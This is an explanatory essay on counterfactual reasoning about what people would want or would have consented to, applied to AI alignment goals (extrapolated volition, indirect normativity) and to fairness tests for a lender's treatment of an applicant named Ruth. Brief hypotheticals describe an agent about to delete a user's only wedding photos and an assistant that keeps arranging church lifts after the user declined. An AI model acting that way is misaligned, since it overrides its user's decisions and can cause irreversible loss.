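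David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single point of view may not be able to contain all this knowledge. If Ana lives the two lives in sequence, the first will affect how she experiences the second. For example, a nun who has spent ten years in jazz clubs does not learn what the convent is like for a woman who has never wanted to be anywhere else. If Ana instead forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover the memories at the end, and her choice could well depend on the order in which she recovers them or on her temperament by then. If it does, the fourth condition fails, because "what Ana would want if fully informed" has several answers.

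The simple theory has another problem, even if the knowledge fits into one mind. In 1978 Robert Shope described the conditional fallacy, which people commit when they explain a fact about the actual situation by what would happen in a different one, and overlook that the change of situation also changes that fact. Suppose Ana is ill and wonders whether to read a leaflet about her illness. A fully informed Ana wouldn't want to read it, because she would already know everything in it. The simple theory therefore implies that the leaflet has no value for the actual Ana, even though she needs it.

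Consent has the same problem. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. The answer to "Would he have consented?" is yes only because the counterfactual includes your asking him.

The usual fix, which Railton adopted, is to treat the informed person as an adviser. We ask what a fully informed Ana would want her actual, uninformed self to do, which is presumably to read the leaflet. The colleague would advise you to wait until he gets back. The Massachusetts court had done much the same for Saikewicz when it told judges to imagine a competent man who takes account of his own incompetence.

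An adviser may still be a poor judge of a life very different from their own. Someone who knew everything might regard Ana's ordinary life as most of us would regard a life with severe brain damage, and might not think it worth much effort to prolong. This danger arose in Saikewicz's case, where one of the trial judge's reasons against chemotherapy was "the quality of life possible for him". Liacos rejected any reading of this phrase that made the value of Saikewicz's life depend on its quality, and took it to refer to the pain and confusion the treatment would cause. The court had to intervene because the counterfactual does not specify how the imagined adviser should value the life of someone who lacks understanding.

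### Extrapolated wishes as a goal for AI

Two proposals in AI alignment use idealised wishes as the goal of a very powerful system. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act on these wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict.

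The last part is a sensible response to the fourth condition. If the Bizet and Verdi problem came up among humanity's wishes, the system would not act on the matter. But someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough, and the antecedent combines several changes of different kinds. "Knew more" can be a fairly modest change, but "had grown up further together" changes everyone's upbringing, which raises the same doubts about what to carry over as imagining a competent Saikewicz.

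Paul Christiano's version of indirect normativity, from 2012, is far more exact. Indirect normativity defines an AI's goal as whatever a certain process would arrive at, instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano described a process that could in principle be written as a mathematical expression. It uses detailed data about a particular person's brain to pick out a model of that person, then places the model in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs. The AI's goal is whatever goal the simulated person finally writes down.

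If the mathematics is complete, the expression has a value, just as a very large sum has a value before anyone adds it up, so the first and fourth conditions are met. For the fifth, the AI would have to estimate the result, because no computer could run the process. The second condition is harder to meet, because after a million years alone with a supercomputer, the simulated person may have little in common with the one whose brain provided the data. The definition would still give an answer, but the original person might reasonably question its relevance to her.

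A designer who asks what people would wish for on reflection wants their wishes to change, and has to say which changes are improvements. This differs from asking for the reward people would have given under a default policy, where the aim is only to remove the AI's influence.

### Who chooses the method of reflection

Suppose Ana has lost her faith and wonders whether to return to it. She could spend a year reading everything scholars have written for and against it, or a year on a silent retreat. The reading would make her an atheist, and the retreat would make her a believer. Would she, on reflection, want to return to her faith?

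A designer might look for a method that is best for everyone, whatever Ana thinks of it. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but Ana may have conflicting desires that no fact resolves. If she cannot work out how to weigh honesty against comfort from what she knows now, it is unclear why knowing more would help. Other suggested improvements, such as vivid imagination, calm or sympathy for others, already favour some values over others.

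The designer might instead use the method that Ana prefers. That respects her, but she may be as undecided about methods as she is about religion. It also leaves no way to correct her present opinion about methods. A cult member may sincerely think that the right way to reflect is to avoid all outside books, and someone who wants to help him would not want to be bound by that view.

We can't identify the better method as the one a person would choose if they reflected properly, because "properly" has to mean according to some method, and that method is what we were trying to find. It also isn't enough that a person would endorse a method after using it. After her year in the library, Ana would say that the retreat works by loneliness and lack of sleep, but after the retreat, she would say that nobody finds God in a library. She would endorse whichever method she had used, as would probably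 someone who had been thoroughly brainwashed.

These arguments do not show that reflection is useless. Different methods of reflection may produce the same wishes, and whether they do is partly an empirical question. Some vagueness is also harmless. Neither the library nor the retreat would make Ana want to torture animals, so a system that refused to help her do so would be following her reflective wishes whichever method it used. As with rival views of what race includes, a designer could try several reasonable methods and act only on the results they share. This would give the system useful guidance, but not a complete set of goals.

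A different reply is to take small steps, so that nobody needs to choose the final method now. Ana first imagines herself rested, free from immediate danger and with a month to think. She has good reason to trust this version of herself more than her current self, including about what to improve next. The rested Ana might ask for better information or a few honest critics, and the Ana who results from that chooses the step after. Since each version endorses the next, none has to vouch for a version very different from itself.

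This reduces the problem. The early steps correct the most obvious defects, such as exhaustion, and Ana would have little reason to reject those corrections. The approach also suits an AI that has to decide something this year and only needs a better judge than a tired user. But Ana's endorsement of each step may not extend to the result of a long series of steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of preserving what Ana cares about, a hundred steps would have only about a 37% chance of preserving it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Once the obvious defects are gone, the remaining choices are like the one between the library and the retreat.

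Even the first steps may not be neutral. Ana's wish for comfort may be strongest when she is tired, so letting her rest favours her wish for honesty. In a group, giving everyone more time and information may favour those who argue well.

Finally, Ana can reject the result. If every method would have led her back to the Church, she might take that as advice. But if she considers it and still declines to go to Mass, an assistant that keeps arranging lifts to the church violates her sovereignty in Enoch's sense, as the daughter does when she holds on to the salt.

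### Developers' instructions to their models

AI companies already rely on modest versions of these ideas. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, whether it is acceptable for a user to rely on the model depends partly on whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter and, within reason, to address what the user implied. When an instruction does not cover a case, this often means working out what the user would have said if the model had asked.

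Two users serve as examples. Priya has Claude write all her code. Tom tells an OpenAI agent to clear out a project folder, and the agent finds that the folder contains the only copies of his wedding photographs.

| Condition | Would Priya endorse her reliance on reflection? | What would Tom have said about the photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Definite change | Only partly, since an evening's thought and a year's are different changes | Yes, someone asks him a question now |
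| Same subject | Yes, if the reflection is short | Yes |
| Change separable from the rest | Doubtful if she reflects with Claude's help | Yes, though the question may remind him of the photographs |
| One answer, or a definite distribution | Perhaps not, if her answer depends on whether she thinks of her deadline or her next job interview | Very probably |
| Evidence | Her stated aims, and what similar users say later | His instruction, and what most people feel about wedding photographs |

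Tom's case resembles that of the unconscious woman, except that he is awake and the agent can ask him. It should leave the photographs where they are and do so, because deleting them would be irreversible. The counterfactual is most useful for small matters he would rather not be asked about, such as whether to delete the temporary files.

Priya's case is closer to Ana's. A designer could make the test more definite by specifying the reflection, for example by asking whether she would still be content with this if she spent ten minutes considering what she wants to be able to do herself in a year's time. That question has an answer for most people, and Claude could learn hers by asking her. It is also narrower than the original test. Someone would have to justify choosing ten minutes rather than an hour, and a year rather than a week, by saying what kind of dependence the company wants to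 prevent.

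## Alternatives that change or drop the counterfactual

Ruth is Black, earns $45,000 a year and has applied for a loan. The lender's software gives her one point for every $1,000 of income, deducts 10 points because people in her ZIP code have often defaulted, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. She has 35, so it refuses her. Lenders once redlined her neighbourhood, meaning they avoided it as too risky, largely because of the race of its residents.

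The software isn't given race, so changing "Black" to "white" in Ruth's file, or changing how anyone perceives her, would leave her at 35. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that such a swap can describe a person who hardly exists, because race and ZIP code are correlated in a segregated city. The paper instead compares each applicant with a real person from another group who has similar finances, and makes no claim about what would have happened to the applicant. But the result depends on the match, since a white applicant earning $45,000 gets the loan if his ZIP code carries no deduction but not if he lives next door to Ruth.

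Other proposals avoid asking what would have happened if Ruth had been white. The table shows what a lender would ask under each, and which of the five conditions for a definite answer would be in doubt.

| Approach | Question | What the lender needs to know | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unjust process | Would her ZIP code predict default if redlining had never happened? | Why ZIP codes predict default | All except "same subject", which does not apply |
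| Backtracking | What else would have been different if the software had approved her? | A causal model, and what she could have changed | One answer; evidence |
| Demographic parity | Do racial groups get loans at the same rate? | Decisions and race | None |
| Equalised odds | Do people who would repay get loans at the same rate in each group, and do people who would default? | Decisions, race and who would repay | Evidence about people it refused |
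| Social determinants | Do approval rates differ between deprived and better-off areas? | Conditions in each area | None |
| Actual consent | Did she validly agree? | What she knew, and what pressure she was under | Usually none |
| Agreed norms | Does the decision follow rules that the people affected agreed on? | The rules, and how people agreed on them | None if they really agreed, several if they only would have |

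### A world without redlining

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from records of past crime, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across a city, to find crimes in progress. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods. Both would probably send fewer if the racial make-up of those neighbourhoods had been different and they had therefore escaped decades of disinvestment. A counterfactual about race therefore doesn't distinguish the two systems, yet the predictions seem less fair than the cameras. Loi and colleagues think the difference lies in why the evidence is informative. A camera would record a robbery in a just society too, but without segregation, past crime would often be a poor guide to future crime.

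Their test has four steps, which a lender could apply to Ruth's ZIP code.

1. Find out why the evidence is informative. Redlining and segregation kept families in her area from building up wealth, so people there have less to fall back on and default more often.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. This one is.
3. Imagine a nearby possible world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. Loi and colleagues think a ZIP code would probably no longer predict creditworthiness.
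4. If it would not, the evidence fails, and there is more reason for caution about using it against someone.

If the lender drops the deduction and changes nothing else, Ruth has 45 points and gets the loan. The lender may still use her ZIP code to help her. Loi and colleagues argue that when injustice has raised a community's risk of diabetes, the case for offering preventive care there becomes stronger. A lender could similarly offer lower fees in redlined areas.

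Ruth's income passes the test, because repayments take up more of a small income in any society. It passes even if she earns less because employers discriminated against her. Loi and colleagues accept this kind of result in medicine. If a drug works less well in people with diabetes, doctors may take that into account, even when injustice helped to cause the diabetes. If Ruth earned $38,000 and would have earned $43,000 without discrimination, the test would let the lender refuse her. Counterfactual fairness would not allow the refusal if the whole difference was an effect of race.

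Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that nobody can change race while keeping everything else fixed. Removing redlining alone may be no easier, since it affected where people lived, whom they married and what they own. Loi and colleagues reply that this objection would make it impossible to assess any causal relation separately from injustice, though the optics of a camera do not depend on housing policy. They add that we need only reasonable confidence about the counterfactual world.

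The reply works for cameras, but ZIP codes are harder because injustice shaped the link between ZIP code and default. If we remove redlining from the 1930s onwards, ninety years of American history change, and it is hard to call the resulting world "nearby". If we instead keep history as it was and end all discrimination last year, families still have their current wealth, so ZIP codes still predict default. The verdict depends on how far back we make the change, and Lewis's preference for late, small changes would favour the second version, in which Ruth's ZIP code passes.

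The test does avoid the problem of identity. It is about ZIP codes and default rather than Ruth herself, so it does not matter whether she would have been born in a world without redlining.

It may not matter exactly how informative ZIP codes would be, either. Even in a just society, people with higher incomes might cluster in some areas. Suppose 12% of borrowers default in Ruth's area and 6% elsewhere, and the gap would have been two percentage points instead of six without redlining. The four steps do not specify whether that counts as a pass. A lender could keep a third of the deduction, which would leave Ruth with about 42 points. She gets the loan as long as the lender removes at least half of the deduction, so a rough estimate is enough in her case.

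But the test covers only the use of evidence. If a loan officer refuses Ruth because he dislikes Black people, he is not using her race as evidence, so the test does not apply. The original question, whether he would have approved her had she been white, is meant for such cases.

### What would explain a different decision

A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws fixed and changes the earlier conditions. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives the example of two production lines that stop whenever a common signal is on. Both have stopped. If someone had forced line A to keep running, line B would still have stopped. On the backtracking reading, line A could have been running only if the signal had been off, so line B would have been running too.

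Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use this idea in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. They suppose a different decision, rather than a different race, and ask what would explain that decision for the person as she is. For Ruth, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The modeller lists what she could have changed, and which features count as her opportunities. Let both lists contain only income, so that her race and address stay fixed.
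2. The modeller infers her background factors from her file.
3. A program redraws the changeable factors at random from their distribution in the population, and runs the unchanged equations.
4. It keeps the draws in which the software approves her, and compares the incomes in them with those in everyone else's approved draws.

Suppose every applicant is equally likely to have an income of $25,000, $35,000, $45,000, $55,000 or $65,000, and half of all applicants live in ZIP codes with the deduction. Ruth needs an income of at least $50,000, while applicants in ZIP codes without the deduction need at least $40,000.

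| Approved draws for | $45,000 | $55,000 | $65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| An applicant without the deduction | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All applicants | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Bynum and colleagues call a rule equal for Ruth if her row matches the row for all applicants on both approvals and refusals. Her row does not match, so the lender's rule fails. The procedure never replaces an equation, so it does not need to assume modularity. This is an advantage over counterfactual fairness for anyone who thinks race and neighbourhood cannot be cleanly separated.

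The result depends heavily on the modeller's lists, though. If the modeller decides that everyone could change address as easily as income, the program redraws addresses too. Ruth's row then matches the population's, and the same rule passes. At least people don't need to agree on what race is before arguing about whether Ruth could have moved.

A lender may also fail this test through no fault of its own. In hiring simulations by Bynum and colleagues, every model that used only changeable features passed when qualifications were balanced across age groups, but no model passed when one qualification depended partly on circumstances related to age. They conclude that even a random predictor would be unfair in the second setting. They also tested four predictors on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. Once they counted the entrance exam score as part of a student's opportunity,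 all four failed, including a random one and one that satisfied counterfactual fairness. A lottery treats everyone alike, but Ruth's approved draws will still contain lower incomes if those were all that was open to her. Bynum and colleagues conclude that someone has to change the process that produced the imbalance. That is reasonable as a judgement about society, but the lender still doesn't know how to decide Ruth's application.

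The answer also depends on how likely the modeller makes each alternative background, as Liu and colleagues note. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) add that data do not generally determine how to pair a person's actual background with an alternative one. They propose that the modeller state which background factors may vary and hold the rest fixed. This prevents irrelevant changes, but too narrow a choice can leave no answer. For example, if Ruth's income could vary only up to $49,000, no permitted alternative would lead to approval.

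Ruth can use backtracking to learn what approval would have required of her and whether it required less of others, but not what the lender would have decided had she been white. She may care more about the requirements if she plans to apply again, but a court judging whether the lender wronged her needs to know what the lender would have decided had she been white.

### Comparing groups

A lender can avoid most of these modelling choices by comparing groups. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, but a lender can satisfy it and still violate counterfactual fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that parity allows a lender to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the approval rates match. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups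 repay at different rates.

They propose equalised odds, which requires the decision to be independent of race among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

for y = 1 (repays) and y = 0 (defaults). A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies the requirement only to people who repay.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the lender approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default.

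| | Ruth's group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 80 |
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 60 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 5 |
| Total approved | 55 | 65 |
| Share of approved who repay | 82% | 92% |

The lender satisfies equalised odds but not parity. When groups repay at different rates, a lender can satisfy both only if people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default, which defeats the purpose of assessing them.

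The last row shows a conflict with calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that the conflict is general. Let the score be an estimated probability of repayment, and let p be the share of a group who would repay. Let y be the average score of those people, and x the average score of the people who would default. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so

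p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y).

If errors are balanced, x and y are the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same too, so the groups must repay at the same rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. In the example, p ÷ (1 − p) is 1.5 for Ruth's group and 4 for the other.

Critics of the COMPAS reoffending score showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and defenders showed that it was about equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, so more data would not have settled which kind of fairness the courts should want.

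Hardt and colleagues also compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for loans than others who would not default. Cut-offs chosen for demographic parity reversed this imbalance, and those chosen for equalised odds or equal opportunity gave results in between.

Equalised odds still involves counterfactuals. The lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that for the rest the outcome is either hidden or undefined. To place Ruth in the right row of the table, the lender has to know whether she would have repaid. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) makes this explicit with counterfactual equalised odds, which uses the outcome each person would have under one fixed decision, such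 as release before trial. Observed outcomes are no substitute, because the decision can affect them. According to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), equalising the observed rates often does not equalise the counterfactual ones.

Still, "had the lender approved her" is a much easier antecedent than "had she been white", because the lender can choose to approve her. It can also estimate repayment rates by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

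The larger loss is that group rates cannot show whether the lender treated Ruth fairly. If she would repay, she may be one of the 15 people in her group who would repay but were refused. Swapping her with one of the 45 who would repay and were approved would not change any figure in the table. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about a university that satisfies parity by admitting, among women, only those who faced fewer barriers. A lender can also meet these criteria even if refused applicants in one group have to do more than those in another to get approved later. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) therefore measures the smallest feasible change that would get each person a loan.

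Group rates cannot show why the lender refused Ruth, either. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. One scores applicants on their financial records and their race, because race helps to predict repayment. The other scores them only on wealth, which differs between races and fully determines their chance of repaying. Race, repayment and the score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result for both lenders. Such a test cannot show whether the lender refused Ruth because she is Black or because she has less money.

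Group criteria are still useful for finding lenders to investigate. An auditor often has only scores and outcomes, and a large gap in error rates is worth knowing about whatever its cause.

### Measuring places

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that researchers should look at the conditions in which people live as well as at their race or sex. They define a social determinant by three requirements. It must describe a setting that many people share, such as a neighbourhood. It must vary between settings largely because of social forces, such as funding decisions. If it is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not have been drawn according to the characteristic being averaged.

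School funding per pupil qualifies. Ruth's race does not, because it belongs to her and not to a setting. Her ZIP code does not qualify either, because it is only an administrative label. A government can improve the schools or the air in a ZIP code, but not the ZIP code itself. The racial composition of a redlined district fails the last requirement, because mapmakers drew such districts by race.

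Grouping people by race and sex can hide large differences between settings. In California census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in low-deprivation areas, $23,800 in medium-deprivation areas and $18,800 in high-deprivation areas. In one American healthcare system with a uniform breast cancer screening guideline, white women's average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the richest and poorest areas. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring "Social Determinant Parity", which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation instead of across races.

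By this measure, Ruth's lender does badly if it approves fewer people in deprived areas, and her white neighbour's refusal counts as much as hers. Remedies based only on race can overlook the neighbour. Tang and colleagues model college admissions where preparation depends on region and not on race, and show that a racial quota can set a higher bar for a white applicant from a poor region than for a minority applicant from a rich one.

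But a lender could satisfy Social Determinant Parity while being crudely racist. If half the applicants in each area are Black and the lender refuses all of them, the approval rate may still be 50% in every area. Tang and colleagues can answer that they want to add social determinants to the study of discrimination, not replace that study. They acknowledge that their admissions model leaves out discrimination within a region.

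They also reply to the view that the causal effect of race already includes the effect of neighbourhoods. Changing race in a model differs from changing a school budget, and a legislature can vote only on the budget. "Had her school been better funded" describes a much more definite change than "had she been white". The effect of that change is still hard to estimate, because residents and neighbourhoods shape each other, and most causal models of fairness treat each person separately.

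### Asking people

The lender now offers to reconsider if Ruth lets its AI agent read a year of her bank transactions. It could predict whether she would agree, but it asks her instead, and she clicks "I agree".

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists what makes consent valid. The person must communicate it without coercion and meet legal requirements such as a minimum age. She must be mentally fit, mean what she says and pay attention, and her relevant beliefs must be true and complete. The other party must not mislead her or have her in its power. Ruth is an adult and nobody threatened her. It is less clear whether she read the terms or knew what the lender could infer from her spending. She may also have been in the lender's power, since she needed the money and could not negotiate. Singh criticises the usual practice in computing of treating a notice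 and a button as sufficient for consent.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that consent can work in AI even when companies ask for it properly. The European Union's data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. But people cannot foresee what a system will infer or generate from their data. The American retailer Target, for example, identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. People also cannot easily withdraw their consent, because a trained model retains the influence of their data.

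These objections are strong against consent for training a general-purpose model but weaker against consent to a narrow request. If the agent reads Ruth's transactions once, for this application, and the lender then deletes them, she can understand most of what she is agreeing to and can change her mind until the decision.

A small counterfactual remains even here. Nobody's beliefs are complete, so we need to know which gaps matter. A natural answer is the gaps that would have changed her decision. If the lender did not mention that it would sell the data, we ask whether she would have agreed had she known. The lender can find out by telling her and asking again.

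An unconscious patient can't give actual consent, so hospitals turned to hypothetical consent. Actual consent also doesn't make the lender's rule fair, because Ruth agreed to a check, not to the deduction for her ZIP code. The lender might say that she accepted its rules by applying, much as John Locke held that people consent to a government by living under it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this sort of consent is empty, because it binds people who never agreed just as it binds people who did.

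### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, instead of what people want or would want, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Their reasons are that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, that these preferences vary with time, context and company, and that the preferences themselves do not determine which of them an AI should satisfy.

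They think some training already works this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers for harmlessness are applying a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy reading.

The norms for an AI system depend on its role. An assistant that works for Ruth should not assume it knows how she weighs a bigger house against a safer budget. It should help her understand the choice and leave it to her, and it should refuse to help her invent income. The lender's software has duties to applicants and to the people whose money it lends. If applicants, lenders and regulators have agreed that the software must ignore ZIP codes, Ruth has 45 points and gets her loan, but if they have agreed to allow ZIP codes, she is refused. Applying the agreed rule doesn't require anyone to establish what race is or what would have happened without redlining, and people can accept the same rule for different reasons.

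But they may not agree, or may agree only because lenders have more bargaining power. Tan and colleagues reply that people will agree more easily on a few standards than on a ranking of all outcomes. They also suggest that an AI could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, which reintroduces the counterfactual.

How much this matters depends on what the hypothetical agreement has to supply. Suppose the parties have banned ZIP codes, and a lender starts using the distance to an applicant's nearest branch, which gives almost the same results. The parties would very probably have banned that too, and the lender can ask them. Actual agreements always have such gaps, and filling them by working out what the parties would have agreed to is ordinary interpretation.

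When there is no agreement to interpret, however, what people would have agreed to depends on how the bargaining is set up. Suppose that dropping the deduction would raise everybody's interest rate from 6% to 6.3%. If people bargain knowing where they live, those in Ruth's area will want the change and many others will oppose it. If they bargain without knowing where they will live, they may all accept it as a kind of insurance. If those with savings can afford to wait, they may get their way. To choose a set-up, a designer needs a view about fair bargaining, just as a designer who appeals to reflection needs a view about good methods of reflection.

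Requiring norms that people *could* agree to avoids the prediction but is too weak, since people could agree to almost anything. Tan and colleagues favour a stricter standard, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which requires norms that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard can be a claim about reasons rather than a counterfactual about Ruth or anyone else. We can assess it by asking whether Ruth's objection to the deduction is stronger than other borrowers' objection to paying 0.3 points more. A designer who relies on this standard has to argue for the answer, because facts about what people would have said don't settle it.

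Role norms lack the attention to the individual that made hypothetical consent attractive. A hospital's software could follow the norm that doctors give transfusions in emergencies, and most patients would be glad of it, but an unconscious patient whose religion forbids transfusions would not. The people who negotiate the norm can add an exception for patients with deep commitments against transfusion, but if this patient has left no written refusal, the software will again have to work out what she would have accepted.
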